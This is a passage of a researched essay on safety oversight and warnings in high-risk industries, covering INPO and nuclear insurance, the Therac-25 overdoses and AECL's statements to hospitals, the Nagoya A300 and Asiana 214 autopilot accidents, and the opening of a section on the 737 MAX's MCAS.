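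Insurance gives the utilities another reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner can be billed for public damage caused by an accident at someone else's reactor. Devanney, in the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective than ...*, argues that Three Mile Island made utilities realise they were in effect insuring one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, underwrites almost all property insurance for nuclear utilities in the United States, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). It is therefore in a good position to insist on INPO membership.

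People in the industry also say that a good INPO score lowers a plant's premium. An anonymous poster on the NukeWorker forum (2012) said so and added that a good score keeps regulators away. A discount is plausible, because an insurer owned by the utilities would want riskier plants to pay more. But a forum post is very weak evidence, and this one gives no figures. The discount could be large enough to influence a utility's spending, or it could matter far less than the opinion of other chief executives.

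### Whether it worked

American reactors became more reliable after the accident. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that they ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident, and that they had produced more than 90 percent of their maximum output over the previous three years. No American commercial reactor has had a comparable accident since 1979.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. All the plants joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and utilities had a commercial reason to keep expensive reactors running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, gave the utilities' teams most of the credit. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. Badly run plants tend to break down, which lowers their output, but a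 plant can also produce more by putting off a shutdown it needs.

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had been developing for years, and neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had stopped it, even though the industry had by then spent two decades sharing lessons, some about this kind of corrosion.

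Much of the official praise for INPO is also less independent than it looks. For example, the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) names INPO as one of the two bodies that prepared it.

INPO probably helped. It created a way for event reports to reach every plant, and it gave the people who read them some power over plants that ignored them. Those changes closely match what went wrong between 1977 and 1979. The evidence that INPO helped in this way is better than the evidence for any particular number of accidents prevented.

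### The case for keeping the reports private

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot read INPO's report on it. Critics argue that INPO does work the public expects from the NRC, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a plant has fixed the problems INPO found. The secrecy also protects INPO, because outsiders cannot check how strictly it inspects plants or how often it has missed problems.

INPO and the utilities reply that confidentiality makes the reviews useful, because plant staff will describe their mistakes more freely to visiting colleagues, and reviewers will write more bluntly, if what they say will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Aviation uses confidential incident reporting for the same reason. The dispute reached the courts after the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1992 a federal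 appeals court allowed the NRC to keep the reports private, partly to protect the government's ability to get such information voluntarily.

The regulator can see the reports, which answers part of the objection. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it also found that the NRC had sometimes decided not to warn the industry about a problem because INPO had already done so. The plants still got the warning, but the public did not get the notice that the NRC would otherwise have published.

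Nobody seems to have measured how much the secrecy increases candour, and doing so would be difficult without publishing some reports to see what happens. The argument for secrecy is strongest for employees' accounts of their own mistakes and weaker for a plant's overall score, which the utility's rivals and insurer may know but people living near the plant do not.

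## Therac-25, 1985 to 1987: a radiation machine with unexplained error codes

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and hospitals had nothing like INPO to warn them about the accidents. Its government-owned Canadian maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. AECL also told staff at two hospitals that there had been no other cases, although it had already investigated one.

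Leveson's *Medical Devices* points out that there was never an official inquiry. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and documents from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL developed and checked its software, so their evidence is much better on what the company said than on why it said it.

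### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Electrons suit tumours near the surface, while X-rays reach deeper tissue. In electron treatment, magnets spread the accelerator's narrow, dangerous beam over a wider area to reduce it to a safe concentration. In X-ray treatment, the machine fired electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger than in electron treatment.

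A turntable carried the equipment for both treatments and rotated the right set into the beam's path. It also had a position with only a mirror, which directed light onto the patient to show the technician where the beam would fall. If the machine produced the strong X-ray beam while the turntable was in the electron or mirror position, the target and filter would not be there to absorb it.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, also offered both treatments. Its separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if the equipment was set up incorrectly. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The software moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches and controlled whether treatment could start. A software error could therefore set the machine up wrongly and defeat the check that should have caught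 the mistake.

AECL had little basis for trusting the software this much. One person had written it over several years, building on code from an older machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

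### What the technicians saw

On 21 March 1986 a technician at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to treat a man who had had a tumour removed from his back. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed that he needed electrons, moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e". She then pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

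A sheet on the side of the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital's manuals contained no further explanation. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. According to Leveson, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work.

The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. The display therefore indicated an underdose, showing only 6 of the 202 requested units as delivered. The technician pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again.

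This was normal practice. After a serious fault, the machine "suspended" treatment and the technician had to reset it completely. After a supposedly minor one, such as Malfunction 54, it only "paused", and the technician could resume treatment up to five times by pressing one key. Pauses were very common, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 faults on some days, all apparently underdoses. The Tyler technician testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

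She also could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up when the second burst hit his arm. A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the hospital kept using the machine for the rest of the day.

### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time. Leveson and Turner collected these estimates for the six patients:

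| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in the 1987 Yakima case | Chronic ulcer and tissue death; survived with minor disability after surgery |
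| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Brain damage; died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

The doses are uncertain because different clinics got very different results when they simulated the faults. The causes of the three 1985 overdoses are also uncertain. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the 1987 Yakima accident, but nobody could confirm it.

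### How a physicist reproduced the Tyler fault

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the March accident and could not reproduce the Malfunction 54 error. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same technician made the same correction from "x" to "e" for another patient, and the error message appeared again.

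Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, immediately took the machine out of service. The technician remembered exactly what she had typed, and after a lot of effort she and Hager made the message appear again. The overdose depended on how quickly they edited the prescription, and Hager had to practise before he was fast enough to trigger it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault, but he succeeded after Hager told him to type faster.

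Leveson and Turner reconstructed what was happening from AECL's description to the FDA:

1. The technician entered "x" and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The software recorded that data entry was complete, even though this only showed that the cursor had reached the bottom once.
2. One routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
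3. The software adjusted the magnets one after another, with a delay for each. It checked for edits only during the first delay, because it then cleared the flag that activated the check.
4. The technician changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were up. The magnet routine missed the change.
5. Another routine, running at the same time, did read the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
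6. The software went on to the next stage with X-ray settings for the beam and electron equipment in its path. It did not compare the two.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of simultaneous activities. The technician had become fast enough with practice to trigger it, but an engineer working carefully through a test was unlikely to.

The Therac-20 had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students used it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' odd ways of editing prescriptions triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error harmed nobody. This is strong evidence that the hardware AECL left out of the Therac-25 would have prevented the Tyler deaths.

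### The counter that returned to zero

The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. The technician had moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then used the "set" command to return it to the treatment position.

While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can only hold values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the technician gave the "set" command at that moment, the software could turn on the full beam with only the mirror in the way.

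Leveson and Turner do not calculate how often this could happen, but their description allows a rough estimate. The software started its tasks every 0.1 seconds. If the set-up routine ran once each time, then:

- The number returned to zero every 256 × 0.1 = 25.6 seconds and stayed there for about 0.1 seconds.
- A "set" command at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a zero, or about 0.4 percent.
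- The chance of at least one coincidence in *n* commands was 1 − (255/256)ⁿ, which passes 50 percent at 178 commands.

Odds of 1 in 256 are too high to be the risk in every treatment. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before its first known accident, many of them repeatedly, so at those odds this fault alone should have caused several overdoses there. Perhaps technicians seldom gave the command with the turntable in the mirror position, or the overdose needed some further condition. But the estimate shows that the window opened regularly, probably during most set-ups. AECL fixed the fault by setting the number to a constant instead of adding to it.

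### What AECL told hospitals

Soon after the first accident, in June 1985, Tim Still, the Marietta clinic's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

After the Hamilton accident in July, AECL sent an engineer to investigate. The company could not reproduce the failure but suspected one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position. On 1 August it wrote to four American hospitals without mentioning that a patient had been hurt. It told them to check visually that the equipment was in the right place and to stop treatment if a certain error appeared.

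In September AECL modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its final report to the FDA, AECL acknowledged that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. The Yakima physicist later wrote that AECL's figure was part of the reason staff had not suspected an overdose in December 1985.

Yakima wrote to AECL in January 1986. AECL's technical support supervisor replied on 24 February that the injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". He gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". In March, according to Hager, AECL staff told him that they knew of no overexposures, and an engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient.

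On 15 April, after Hager had reproduced the fault, AECL told all its customers to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The letter did not describe the defect or explain why the key was dangerous. The FDA objected that the letter made the inconvenience of losing the key seem more important than the risk, and on 2 May the agency told AECL to write to customers again.

### What AECL knew and what it had not found out

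AECL apparently did not know about either software fault when it called an overdose impossible. Its engineers tried and failed to reproduce the accidents. But in 1985 they had found and supposedly fixed problems with the cursor-up key at Marietta and another clinic. Nobody has established whether those problems were related to the Tyler fault. AECL was partly responsible for its ignorance, because its safety analysis ignored software errors and its early investigations looked only at hardware.

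AECL's statements about other cases are much harder to excuse. By March 1986 it had investigated the Hamilton injury and received Yakima's complaint. The Marietta patient had sued it the previous autumn, and AECL itself acknowledged learning of the lawsuit in March. AECL's statement to Hager was therefore false if his account is accurate, and its letter to Yakima was at best misleading.

The people who made these statements may not have known everything the company knew. FDA investigators found that AECL had no system for following up suspected accidents. AECL may also have regarded the Hamilton accident as a switch problem it had already solved. But Hager remembered that the quality assurance manager was among those who told him there had been no other cases, and a man in that job should have known about Hamilton. AECL had a clear interest in keeping quiet, with a lawsuit pending and machines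 to sell. The documents do not show that anyone decided to deceive the hospitals, so the statements could have resulted from concealment or bad internal communication.

### Reporting rules, users and the FDA

American law required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals did not have to report anything until Congress changed the law in 1990, so reporting depended mostly on the company with the most to lose. Leveson and Turner write that the FDA apparently did not hear about the Marietta accident until after the Tyler accidents. They also cite a GAO study that found the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

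The FDA did not test the Therac-25 before it went on sale. AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market.

In November 1985, before the Tyler accidents, Canada's regulator told AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, so that technicians could not simply press "P" to continue. AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. It also did not install an independent device to measure the turntable's position, which the regulator and the Hamilton clinic had both requested. Such a device could probably have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima.

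Hospitals had mostly learned about the accidents from each other. In the summer of 1986 they formed a user group, which first met at a conference of medical physicists. Everyone there complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". Some hospitals had already added their own safety hardware, including an interlock at Vancouver that AECL considered redundant.

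The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL's first version, in June, contained six items. The FDA spent months asking for test plans and software documentation, some of which did not exist, while clinics kept using the machine. AECL's quality assurance manager later said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the January 1987 overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them.

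In February 1987 the FDA and the Canadian authorities told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. The recommendation lasted until August. The FDA allowed exceptions, with extreme caution, for patients who might urgently need the treatment.

The user group met again in March, this time with AECL and both countries' regulators. They reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes in one day. Gordon Symonds, a Canadian regulator, considered the meeting very important in resolving the problems. AECL refused the hospitals' request to see the source code and could not name the two outside experts who it said had reviewed the software.

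AECL's final plan, in July 1987, replaced the cryptic error codes with meaningful messages and made every fault in the dose-measuring system suspend treatment. It also added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a device that showed technicians the turntable's position. The beam could no longer turn on with the turntable in the mirror position.

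The FDA had insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable because it doubted that anyone would find every software error. Edward Miller, the FDA official who had discussed the Yakima accident with AECL, wrote that year that thousands of hours of use in factories and hospitals had not revealed faults that depended on such precise timing. He added that he would not be surprised if more appeared, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

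## Two airliner accidents with poorly described autopilot behaviour: Nagoya 1994 and San Francisco 2013

The Therac-25 injured patients because its software had faults, but automation can also contribute to an accident when it works as designed and its operators expect something else. This happened to an Airbus crew at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 and to a Boeing crew at San Francisco in 2013. Both manufacturers had already heard that their designs could cause trouble for pilots.

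### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R from Taipei was approaching Nagoya in good weather with 271 people on board. The co-pilot was flying by hand when, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the GO lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around). The lever sits below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots pull it in the same direction as they move the thrust lever to reduce thrust.

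When a pilot pushes the control wheel forward, the elevator, a hinged panel at the back of the tail, pushes the nose down. The elevator is attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface that can also tilt. On the A300, the two together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, so the stabilizer can overpower the elevator, as it also could on the 737 MAX.

According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese account, the aircraft hit the ground 100 seconds after the co-pilot triggered the lever:

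1. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet. The captain noticed what the co-pilot had done and told him to "disengage it".
2. After 13 seconds, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, perhaps hoping to get back to the normal descent path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began a go-around.
3. The co-pilot kept pushing the control wheel to descend. The autopilots responded by tilting the stabilizer nose-up, from 5.3 degrees to its limit of 12.3 degrees, in about 17 seconds.
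4. After 44 seconds, the co-pilot disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. He told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.
5. The aircraft had slowed, and a function meant to prevent stalls automatically raised the thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so the extra thrust forced the nose up further.
6. The captain took over and pushed the control wheel fully forward. He then gave up the landing and added thrust to climb away. The nose rose to 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

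The accident killed 264 people, and seven survived.

The captain had read the display correctly and twice told the co-pilot that the aircraft was in go-around mode, so this was not ordinary mode confusion. But the pilots did not manage to leave the mode. Pressing the landing-mode button did not cancel a go-around unless a pilot had first selected other modes for both vertical and sideways steering. The Commission inferred that the crew had used only the landing button. The co-pilot also seems to have tried the stabilizer switches three times, but they do not work while an autopilot is on.

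It is less clear why the captain kept telling him to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on. He may also have believed from his experience of Boeing 747s that a pilot could safely overpower them. The A300 did allow pilots to help the autopilot by pressing on the control wheel while the aircraft was lining up with the radio beams to the runway. The Commission thought this might have led the crew to believe they could do the same throughout an approach.

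### Three earlier incidents

Airbus crews had pushed against the autopilot with similar results at least three times before. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of the accident and its history, describes these incidents:

| Date | Aircraft | Autopilot mode | Steepest nose-up angle | Lowest reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1985 | A300-600 | Holding an altitude while the crew tried to keep descending | 24 degrees | 119 knots |
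| 9 January 1989 | A300B4, Helsinki | Go-around, triggered by accident | Over 35 degrees | 94 knots |
| 11 February 1991 | A310, Moscow | Go-around, selected deliberately | About 88 degrees | 30 knots |
| 26 April 1994 | A300-600R, Nagoya | Go-around, triggered by accident | 53 degrees | Below 75 knots |

The Moscow crew went through four steep climbs, the last of which took them to 11,755 feet. They thought the autopilot was still on and did not recognise the stabilizer's position. They regained control partly because they moved the stabilizer back without meaning to. At about 860 feet, the Helsinki captain had made almost the same mistake as the Nagoya co-pilot, but he turned the stabilizer back with a hand wheel.

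These were clear precursors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had also heard of a similar event on an Eastern Airlines A300 at Atlanta in 1987, but was still trying to confirm that report when it wrote to the FAA about Nagoya in August 1994.

### A fix that airlines could postpone

Airbus responded to the 1985 incident by changing the autopilot so that it would disconnect if a pilot pushed or pulled the control wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. The French aviation authority approved this in March 1988. But the change did not apply in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing, and the next two incidents both involved go-around mode. When Airbus included the change in a bulletin to airlines in 1989, the bulletin did not mention it.

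On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued another bulletin, which extended the automatic disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. It came more than four years after Helsinki and more than two after Moscow, which the Commission considered too slow.

A manufacturer could mark such a bulletin "Mandatory", "Recommended", "Desirable" or "Optional". Airbus chose "Recommended". According to the FAA, Airbus gave operational benefits or passenger comfort as the reason for the change. An airline engineer who read this would have had little reason to think that the change could prevent a crash.

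China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993 and judged it not urgent. The airline had six aircraft of this type, each with two of the computers that needed changing, and it had six spare computers. It could not do the work itself and had to send the computers to the manufacturer's repair centre in Singapore. To avoid extra shipments, it decided to have each computer modified the next time it broke down.

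That plan would have taken years, because it depended on the old computers breaking down. The airline had sent away four broken computers in 1991, eight in 1992 and one by August 1993, or about five a year. At that rate, replacing the 12 computers in its aircraft would have taken almost two and a half years, even if every breakdown had involved a different one. None broke down between the bulletin and the accident, so the airline modified none.

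Other airlines were probably not much quicker. The Singapore centre did not start this work until December 1993, and the centres in France and the United States started in April 1994, the month of the accident.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed 12 factors that caused the accident, including the bulletin's category and the lack of a prompt French order to apply the bulletin. It thought the "Recommended" label had considerably influenced the airline's decision. Airbus had sent airlines summaries of the earlier incidents but had not properly explained their technical background, so the airlines hardly understood why the change was needed.

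A "Mandatory" label would not necessarily have prevented the accident. When the French authority ordered the change in August 1994, it gave airlines 24 months. If the same 24 months had started in June 1993, the aircraft could still have been flying unmodified in April 1994. The FAA gave airlines 60 days. A week after the accident, Taiwan's authority ordered China Airlines to act promptly, and the airline finished the work by 7 September, about four months later.

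Airbus stood to benefit from labelling the change "Recommended" rather than mandatory. A mandatory change would have implied that the aircraft was unsafe without it, and customers would have had to take computers out of service sooner. But the Commission did not establish why Airbus chose the milder label, and Airbus had told airlines about the incidents, so this does not look like concealment. An optional fix allows a known hazard to persist even if nobody hides it. The maker has offered a solution, the airline has followed the maker's view of its urgency, and the regulator has not objected to either. Until the fix is installed, pilots have to avoid the hazard themselves.

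### What the A300 manual and training covered

In January 1991, after the Helsinki incident, Airbus added a caution to the pilots' manual that if a pilot pushed against the autopilot, it would keep moving the stabilizer, and that this could be hazardous in landing and go-around modes. The manual also instructed pilots to disconnect the autopilot before changing the aircraft's path with the controls.

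The Commission nevertheless found the manual hard to understand. The manual described a pilot's ability to overpower the autopilot as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, but it prohibited pilots from overpowering an autopilot that was working normally and gave no criterion for telling the two situations apart. A pilot whose aircraft would not descend could reasonably suspect a malfunction and find that the manual both permitted and prohibited overpowering the autopilot.

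The instructions for leaving go-around mode were misleading too. When a pilot selected a new vertical mode, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared from the display, but part of go-around mode remained active until the pilot also selected a new lateral mode. The manual did not systematically explain how to recognise and recover from an extreme stabilizer position.

China Airlines used a report on the Moscow incident to train its crews, but neither of the Nagoya pilots had joined the A300-600R fleet at the time. The captain trained on a Thai simulator in 1992 with an old checklist that did not cover misuse of the autopilot in a go-around. French and Taiwanese officials and staff told the investigators that the simulator could not reproduce the effect of pushing against the autopilot in go-around mode.

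The co-pilot trained in France later that year, and his instructor ticked off an item called "demonstrate AP [autopilot] misuse in go-around". Nobody could establish what the instructor had shown him. If the co-pilot did practise this, he failed to recognise a hazard he had been taught about some 18 months before the accident, which makes it doubtful that a clearer manual alone would have been enough.

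He also had very little to alert him to the stabilizer's movement. A sound called the "whooler" played when a pilot moved the stabilizer continuously with the electric switches, and Airbus had originally designed the A300-600 to make the same sound when the autopilot moved it. But the British aviation authority asked for fewer of these warnings during the final moments of automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound whenever the autopilot was in command. The only remaining cues were a position indicator and two turning wheels beside the pilots' seats, outside their normal view and in a dark cockpit.

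The NTSB (1994) told the FAA that the lack of a warning when the stabilizer moved appeared to be unique to the A300 and A310. It found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots had several ways of disconnecting when a pilot opposed them, at any height and in any mode. The NTSB concluded that an automatic disconnection or a warning would probably have prevented the Nagoya accident.

The crew also made serious mistakes. The co-pilot did not report how hard he had to push, and the captain did not check whether his instructions had worked and took over late. But they had under a minute between switching on the autopilots and the captain's decision to climb away, and the position of the stabilizer was easy to miss. The lack of an automatic disconnection and a warning therefore seems to have mattered more than any lapse in monitoring. Poor descriptions of the autopilot and poor training left the crew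 less able to work out what was wrong.

The French order and the FAA's directive required airlines to revise their flight manuals as well as change the computers. After the change, the autopilot still would not disconnect below 400 feet in go-around mode. Airbus argued that pilots would need only small movements of the controls at that height. The NTSB feared that the stabilizer could still reach its limit before landing and wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any height.

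The wider problem extended beyond Airbus to the MD-11, built by Douglas's successor company. On 8 June 1997, an MD-11 crew moved the controls by hand while the autopilot was engaged. The aircraft pitched violently near Nagoya, seriously injuring four people. Another MD-11 crew had a similar upset, and the NTSB later wrote a letter raising concerns about the warnings and training that MD-11 pilots received.

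Nagoya was one of the accidents that led the FAA to set up its Human Factors Team. The team identified hazardous stabilizer positions as a general problem in how pilots and autopilots interact. It also found that flight manuals did not adequately describe what autopilots could and could not do.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people on board. The pilot flying was training to be a 777 captain. The experienced 777 captain next to him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

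The accident involved the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the thrust to keep the aircraft at a selected speed. In flight level change mode, it instead sets the thrust for a climb or descent, while the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back by hand in this mode, the autothrottle switches to HOLD mode and leaves them there.

With the autopilot on, this can be safe, because the autopilot still controls the speed. But if the pilot disconnects the autopilot and sets the nose position by hand, neither system controls the speed, so the pilot has to.

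The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes how the crew got into this combination. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above its intended path, so the pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. But, as the Flight Safety Foundation explained, he had recently set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb.

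He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and lowered the nose. The autothrottle switched to HOLD, and none of the three pilots noticed the change on the display.

Asiana's rules required an approach to be stable by 500 feet. At that point the aircraft was only slightly high and had just reached the correct speed of 137 knots. But its speed was falling quickly, its engines were still at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing, but they continued.

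At about 200 feet the pilots realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck a sea wall in front of the runway, the tail broke off, and three passengers died.

Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, before a visual landing and then switching one back on. The crew did not follow this practice exactly, and the two switches were never off at the same time. If both had been off, even briefly, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and kept the aircraft at 137 knots.

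The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle to resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers. He also thought it would switch on automatically if needed to keep the aircraft above a safe minimum speed. The autothrottle had this feature, but it did not work in HOLD mode. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of the autothrottle. Surveys had found similar gaps among pilots of other aircraft.

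### Boeing's case and Asiana's case

Asiana acknowledged that the likely cause was the crew's failure to monitor and maintain the speed and to abandon the landing. But it argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. The public broadcaster KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem after test pilots encountered it on the newer 787, which the regulators still certified.

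Boeing replied that the system was certified and that the crew should have watched their speed. It said all the aircraft's systems had "performed as designed", according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*, and warned that any redesign could have unintended consequences. Boeing held that pilots should ultimately be in charge of the aircraft. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reported that the company had applied this principle to HOLD for more than 30 years on the 747, 757, 767, 777 and 787.

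The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, and the crew's inadequate monitoring of speed and late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had both described inadequately. This made pilots more likely to make mistakes with the modes.

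Boeing was right that the crew could have prevented the accident without knowing anything about HOLD. The speed was on their displays, and under Asiana's rule at 500 feet they should have abandoned the landing. Descending at 1,200 feet per minute, they had about 15 seconds between 500 and 200 feet. The 777 had also been in service since 1995 without a fatal accident, so other crews had either understood the system or caught their mistakes in time.

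But this does not explain why trained pilots stopped watching their speed. The NTSB attributed it to their expectations, a heavy workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it, so the poor monitoring resulted partly from the misunderstanding. Certification showed that the system met the rules, not that pilots understood it, and some of the doubts had come from the regulators' own pilots.

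Asiana's argument is weaker about its own choices. The airline was responsible for the training, and its policy was to use automation as much as possible. According to the slides for the NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation, its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more practice at flying the 777 by hand, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. The instructor had also never supervised a trainee on a normal flight while an experienced instructor observed.

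Monitoring therefore seems to have mattered more at San Francisco than at Nagoya, where the captain had noticed the mode but did not understand its consequences. Boeing's description and Asiana's training both contributed to the pilot's mistaken belief, but it is hard to say which contributed more, and the NTSB criticised them together. Gaps in several Asiana pilots' knowledge suggest a problem with the airline's teaching, but they could also have come from the manual it based its courses on.

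The NTSB made 27 recommendations after the accident. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to improve its autothrottle documentation and training for the 777, and then to require airlines to use that training. It also wanted Asiana to encourage more manual flying. According to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014), the NTSB asked Boeing to add a warning to the manual about this sequence of events.

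These fixes also began as requests, because the NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. One of them, a low-speed alert for landing approaches, did not depend on pilots remembering how HOLD worked. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it to prevent stalls during cruise, and it gave too little warning close to the ground. The NTSB wanted the new alert to account for the aircraft's height and the time its engines needed to build up thrust.

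## The 737 MAX: what MCAS did and what pilots had been told

The A300 and 777 manuals described some of the automation badly, but they did describe it. The 737 MAX manual did not explain MCAS. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, whose crew landed safely without finding out what was wrong.

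### Why the new engines led to MCAS

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, first certified in 1967. Its engines burn less fuel than those on the previous generation, the 737NG, but are larger. Because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

This changed how the aircraft behaved close to a stall, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. At steep angles the engine casings also produced lift, ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushed the nose up. The pilot then needed less effort to pull the nose up further towards a stall, but certification rules require the controls to resist the pilot there. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, a NASA paper by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, says Boeing designed MCAS to reproduce the feel and pitching behaviour of the 737NG. MCAS moved the horizontal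 stabilizer to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to raise it.

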